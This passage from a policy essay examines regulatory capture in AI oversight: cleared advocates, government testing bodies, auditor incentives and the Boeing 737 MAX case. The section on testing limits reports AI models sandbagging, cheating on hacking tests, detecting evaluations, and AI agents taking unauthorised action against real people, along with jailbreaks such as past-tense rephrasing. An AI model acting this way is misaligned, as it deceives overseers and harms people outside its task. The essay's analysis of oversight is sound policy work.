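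The advocate can see the evidence but cannot show it to the people it represents. If the advocate agrees that a model is safe to release, those people cannot tell whether the evidence was good or the developer won the advocate over. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted all the members to have the information.

Suppose members think there is a 20 percent chance that their advocate is captured. A captured advocate never objects to a release, while an honest one objects whenever the developer has cheated, which happens in one release out of ten. After one release without an objection, the chance that the advocate is captured is

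0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.22.

The members have learned almost nothing. After ten releases without an objection, the same calculation puts the probability that the advocate is captured at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰), or about 42 percent. An honest advocate who reviews ten safe releases in a row therefore looks increasingly like a captured one. A single public objection would remove the suspicion, because captured advocates never object in this example. That gives an honest advocate a reason to object publicly to a safe model.

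The members have a similar bias, since on Ayres and Braithwaite's calculation an uninformed group always prefers to enforce. A clearance informs the advocate but not the members. If the members can replace the advocate, they may well choose somebody more aggressive. If they cannot, nobody outside government can remove an advocate who has betrayed their interests.

Excluding outside groups entirely does not avoid this problem, because they will still oppose developers and officials. They will do so through lawsuits over documents and campaigns for bans, and they will know less about which models warrant opposition.

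### Rivals, delay and legislators

One reply is to give clearance to several rival advocates. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of being captured, the chance that all are captured is 4 percent with two advocates and 0.8 percent with three. The public could also learn from their disagreements without seeing the evidence. If two advocates accept a release and a third objects, members of the first two groups have a reason to ask questions.

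In practice the chances would not be independent. The advocates might hire from the same few companies, hope to work for them later and rely on the same tests. The government would also decide who gets a clearance, and American courts seldom overrule such decisions, so an administration could exclude the critics it most dislikes. A legislature or court could instead choose the advocates and give them fixed terms, but someone would still have to vet them. Leicht also wants several evaluators and suggests rotating them, but accepts that they would still share blind spots and need government oversight.

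Delayed publication would let members check an advocate's record later. An advocate tempted by a job at a developer would have to consider how the decision will look in three years. Many secrets would have lost their value by then, because companies would have fixed the jailbreaks and competitors would have caught up with the training methods. The state laws require developers to keep unredacted documents for years, so the material would still exist, but no state requires developers to publish it. Delayed publication would also not help someone harmed by a model in the meantime, and some biological details should never be published.

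An advocate could immediately publish the bare fact that it asked the regulator to act and the regulator refused. This would reveal no technical secret, though it might alarm investors and alert attackers to the existence of a weakness. These disclosures would be more informative if advocates also had to say when they had no objection. Members could then see how often each advocate objected and, once the documents were released, how often it had been right.

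Reporting to legislators makes use of the existing rivalry between parties. New York must send its yearly report to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, so the opposition will see it even if the governor's allies would prefer to ignore it. But the report's incident figures will be anonymised and combined, so it will be hard to tell whether officials were too lenient with a particular developer. California can send its legislature the incident reports themselves, but isn't required to.

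Legislators who see secret evidence face the same difficulty as a cleared advocate. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the government had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

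## Whether anyone outside the developers can judge the technical evidence

An advocate or legislator with clearance to read a developer's secret test results still has to work out whether the results show that the model is safe. The regulator has the same difficulty. If it cannot tell compliance from cheating, tit-for-tat will reward some firms that cheated and punish some that cooperated.

In the mild-conflict case, a public-interest group's errors were enough to make cheating the better choice when it misjudged the firm one time in five. A regulator that misreads technical evidence as often could have the same effect.

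### What an overseer has to judge

An overseer needs to know what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. It also needs to know whether the developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. It must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with little to measure it against. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that older safety-critical industries often set numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

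Developers start with a large advantage over outsiders. They know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. They also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders cannot repeat the developers' work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What tests can show

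Tests are good at proving that a danger exists. A New York Times reporter watched staff at Britain's AI Security Institute try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The chatbot refused at first, but it produced a recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Developers can hardly dispute findings like these, and regulators can act on them without knowing how the models work.

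A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. A model that gives in to one harmful request in every 1,000 would still refuse all 3,000 harmful requests in a test about 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If people made a million harmful requests a day, that model would give in to about a thousand of them. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test ones, and attackers will look for requests that don't. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which merely putting a harmful request in the past tense got round a model's safety training.

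A model can also score well on tests and still behave badly in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests.

Models can increasingly tell tests from real use, and in experiments some have scored lower than they could have, which researchers call sandbagging. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. It has also found that letting a model use more computing power changes how capable it appears, so two honest testers with different budgets could disagree about the same model. Earlier in the year Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked at Anthropic's Claude Opus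 4.6 before its release. According to Anthropic's own report on the model, Claude remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment.

Testing can be dangerous too. During a routine evaluation at the British institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened its security. Campaign groups that wanted to run such tests would need similar precautions, which few of them could afford.

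Most of these limits also apply to the developers. Their staff have more time with a model and know more about its history, but they cannot prove that it is safe either. An overseer therefore has to judge how much confidence the developer's evidence deserves, which requires people who could have run the tests themselves.

### Government testers

Britain has the strongest team. Its AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. The institute's leaders include people who used to run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model.

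Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale removed the conflict of interest, but he gave up a large gain, since the company's value has since multiplied many times.

The institute has no regulatory power, so its access depends on the developers' consent. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers are not told how top models are trained, but the institute describes its access to developers' methods as "privileged". Both could be true if developers explain their general approach but withhold the details.

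The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million, including a loan, and estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. IFP based this estimate on a typical technical salary of $195,200 and says senior researchers would have to earn more than the normal federal maximum.

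CAISI has good people, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, and it has access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But Transformer found that Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered and none that CAISI had discovered. CAISI also seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it in June, with little effect on the decision.

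Political control has weakened CAISI further. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter urging officials to allow publication. The White House has since asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The government has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money, but such ties could also make it harder for staff to publish findings that the president dislikes.

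Unlike the other two, the EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand evidence. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules and assess the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030.

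The office has attracted researchers from Google and the British institute. However, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, and was still looking for a head of its safety unit. A recruitment notice from the European Commission (2026) offers one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total. Short contracts bring in people with recent experience, but many will need another job in a few years, and developers are obvious employers. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) describes the appointment of a panel of 60 independent experts, which the office can also consult.

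### How industry influences policy

Two studies have looked for signs of capture in AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Form of influence | Interviews that identified it |
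|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to people of high status | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about Stigler's concern that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors.

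The numbers show how many interviews raised each form of influence, but they are a poor guide to how much any of them changed policy. Wei and colleagues found interviewees partly through people they knew and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some answers. Nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the interviews offer little evidence of how regulators and developers behave once enforcement begins.

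In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles and marked each reported use of 27 "mechanisms of capture". They found 249 instances. The most common justification for them, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

The total depends heavily on which articles they read. They took 25 from their own collection of articles about capture and the other 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. The two people who read each article initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35, though they later discussed their differences and agreed on a final list.

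The list of mechanisms is also broad, and includes breaking copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do, which may be wrong but need not involve a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how far capture has occurred or what caused it. Neither study proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because neither shows that industry moved a policy away from the public interest. But the nine interviews that mentioned control of information point to a danger that Ayres and Braithwaite's model largely leaves out.

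### Capture through risk estimates

In that model, a regulator tolerates cheating once α, its degree of capture, exceeds *h*/(*h* + *g*), where *h* is the public's loss and *g* is the firm's gain from escaping punishment. Suppose skipping a safety measure is worth $100 million to a developer and might lead to a disaster costing $10 trillion. The threshold then depends on how likely the regulator thinks the disaster is.

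| Estimated chance of disaster | Expected public loss | α above which the regulator tolerates cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 0.91 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | 0.09 |

If the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the regulator knows it, the developer would be let off only if it could make the regulator care about almost nothing except the developer's profits. Few officials would go that far for a friend or a future job. But if the developer persuades the regulator that the chance is 1 in a million, a little sympathy is enough. If enforcing the rule would also cost the public $20 million, perhaps because it delays a useful product, a regulator who believes the chance is 1 in a million would let the developer off even with an α of zero.

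Where the possible harm is enormous, a regulator seems more likely to fail by adopting the developer's estimate of the risk than by knowingly betraying the public. This assumes that officials weigh remote disasters as the formula does. Many people give them less weight, which would make ordinary capture easier than the table suggests.

Several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, which suggests that developers sometimes err on the side of caution. But an honest mistake in a developer's estimate of a model's risks would mislead the regulator as much as a lie, and tripartism would not help if the public-interest group relied on the same estimate.

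### Boeing's 737 MAX

Something similar happened in aviation with Boeing's 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane. American law lets the agency delegate much of this work to a manufacturer's own employees, and a few dozen officials oversaw about 1,500 of them at Boeing. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, but the agency never had complete information about what it could do. Aviation authorities from several countries concluded in a 2019 review that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

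Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived officials about MCAS.

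The committee also found that the agency's managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. But even officials who wanted to be strict about MCAS would have depended on Boeing to learn that it was dangerous.

Aviation regulators had decades of experience, detailed standards and the power to ground a plane. Overseers of AI have less of all three. But the British institute tests models itself, which gives it a source of evidence that the American agency lacked on MCAS.

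### Candidates for the third party

Independent evaluators have the most relevant skills. METR, a non-profit in California founded by a former OpenAI researcher, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks. It does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research has done paid work for developers. Both need a developer's permission to access a model before its release, and an evaluator with a reputation for harshness may not be invited back.

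Evaluators can lose some independence when they get better access. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR received unusually detailed information from OpenAI. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it, a condition that METR said did not apply to its other reports. Evaluators can still object openly. In the same year, Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice when it released the finished model. Readers had to trust Anthropic that it had fixed the problem in the finished version.

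Donations avoid direct payment by developers, but a few philanthropists pay for much of the independent work on AI safety. The main donor behind one of the largest funders, Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. That doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding, but Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rivals to be able to replace a watchdog, and rivals who apply to the same donors are not entirely independent of each other.

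Campaign groups can do useful work without a laboratory. In February 2026 one of them, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The group could make its case from public documents because the dispute was about what the company had promised, but it could not have checked OpenAI's claims about what the model could do.

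A union of developers' employees would know much more, and an elected safety researcher could play the role that Ayres and Braithwaite gave to factory safety representatives. But few of these employees belong to a union, and many own shares in the company, so they lose money if a release is delayed. Unions in other industries have good reason to contest AI's effects on jobs, but they are no better able than a consumer group to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

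Insurers can hire experts and charge careless firms more, but an insurer has no stake in losses beyond what its policy covers. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, the insurer expects to lose $1 million a year. If the disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, the expected loss to everyone is $1 billion a year. The insurer therefore has reason to spend only about a thousandth of what prevention is worth to the world. Some insurers don't want the business at all. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI from their policies.

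Business customers notice when a model is unreliable or leaks their data. They have much less reason to investigate whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, and may resent any check that delays the next version.

Rival developers have the expertise and computing power to judge the technical evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results, including criticisms. But a rival gains if a competitor's release is delayed, and it may prefer to overlook a weakness that its own models share. Rivals' evidence would be valuable if someone independent checked it, but it would be unwise to let one developer decide whether another may release a model.

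### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in Gujarat shows how much an auditor's incentives matter. The state required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers changed this system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

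Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, as Illinois will. Anthropic's draft bill would ensure that payment doesn't depend on the result, but most of the problem would remain, because an auditor can still hope to be hired again. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much the central pool would have achieved without the repeat measurements and the bonuses.

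Those repeat measurements are also harder to apply to AI. An engineer can check a pollution reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney and comparing the numbers. If a second team reruns a test on the same AI model, it can catch an auditor who made up the results, but if the test itself misses the danger, both teams will miss it. Central payment would make auditors more honest but would not improve the science of testing.

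### Private regulators and public auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) and propose a market in regulation. Governments would decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, could pay enough to attract experts, and would lose their licences if they failed to deliver the outcomes.

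Transformer reports that a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposes a weaker version, under which CAISI would license independent organisations to audit models. Developers would have to use one of these organisations but would not have to follow its recommendations.

Hadfield and Clark recognise that developers might capture the private regulators, and rely on the government to prevent it. The small number of developers makes capture hard to prevent. If six developers of similar size were split equally among three private regulators, each regulator would lose half its income if one client left. A developer could threaten to move to a more lenient regulator, much as banks could choose IndyMac's regulator, which competed for them by promising to be lax. The government could stop this by assigning regulators at random, as in Gujarat, but that would also remove much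 of the competition that is supposed to improve the regulators' methods.

The government would also struggle to tell from outcomes whether a private regulator is doing its job. Suppose it wants each developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster to be no more than 1 in 1,000, and a lax regulator allows 1 in 100. With five developers over ten years, the chance of no disaster is still 61 percent (0.99⁵⁰). If the regulator had just met the target, the chance would be 95 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the regulator had done its job. The government would have to inspect the regulator's methods instead, which requires the same experts whose scarcity made private regulation attractive.

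The alternative is a public auditor, whose own staff would examine developers and whose budget would not depend on pleasing them. The main objection is that, as CAISI's experience shows, a public body can lose its director in four days and its right to publish soon afterwards, even without a request from developers. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would help, though a determined government could still underfund the auditor.

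A levy on developers could pay for it, as levies on utilities pay for some consumer advocates. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million. Split among six developers, that would be $14 million each, or 0.07 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. The same fund could pay private evaluators such as METR, and the public auditor could decide who tests which model. Evaluators would then depend on the auditor's goodwill for work and access instead of the developers', so a second public body with its own experts would have to check that the auditor was not favouring evaluators who gave it the findings it wanted.
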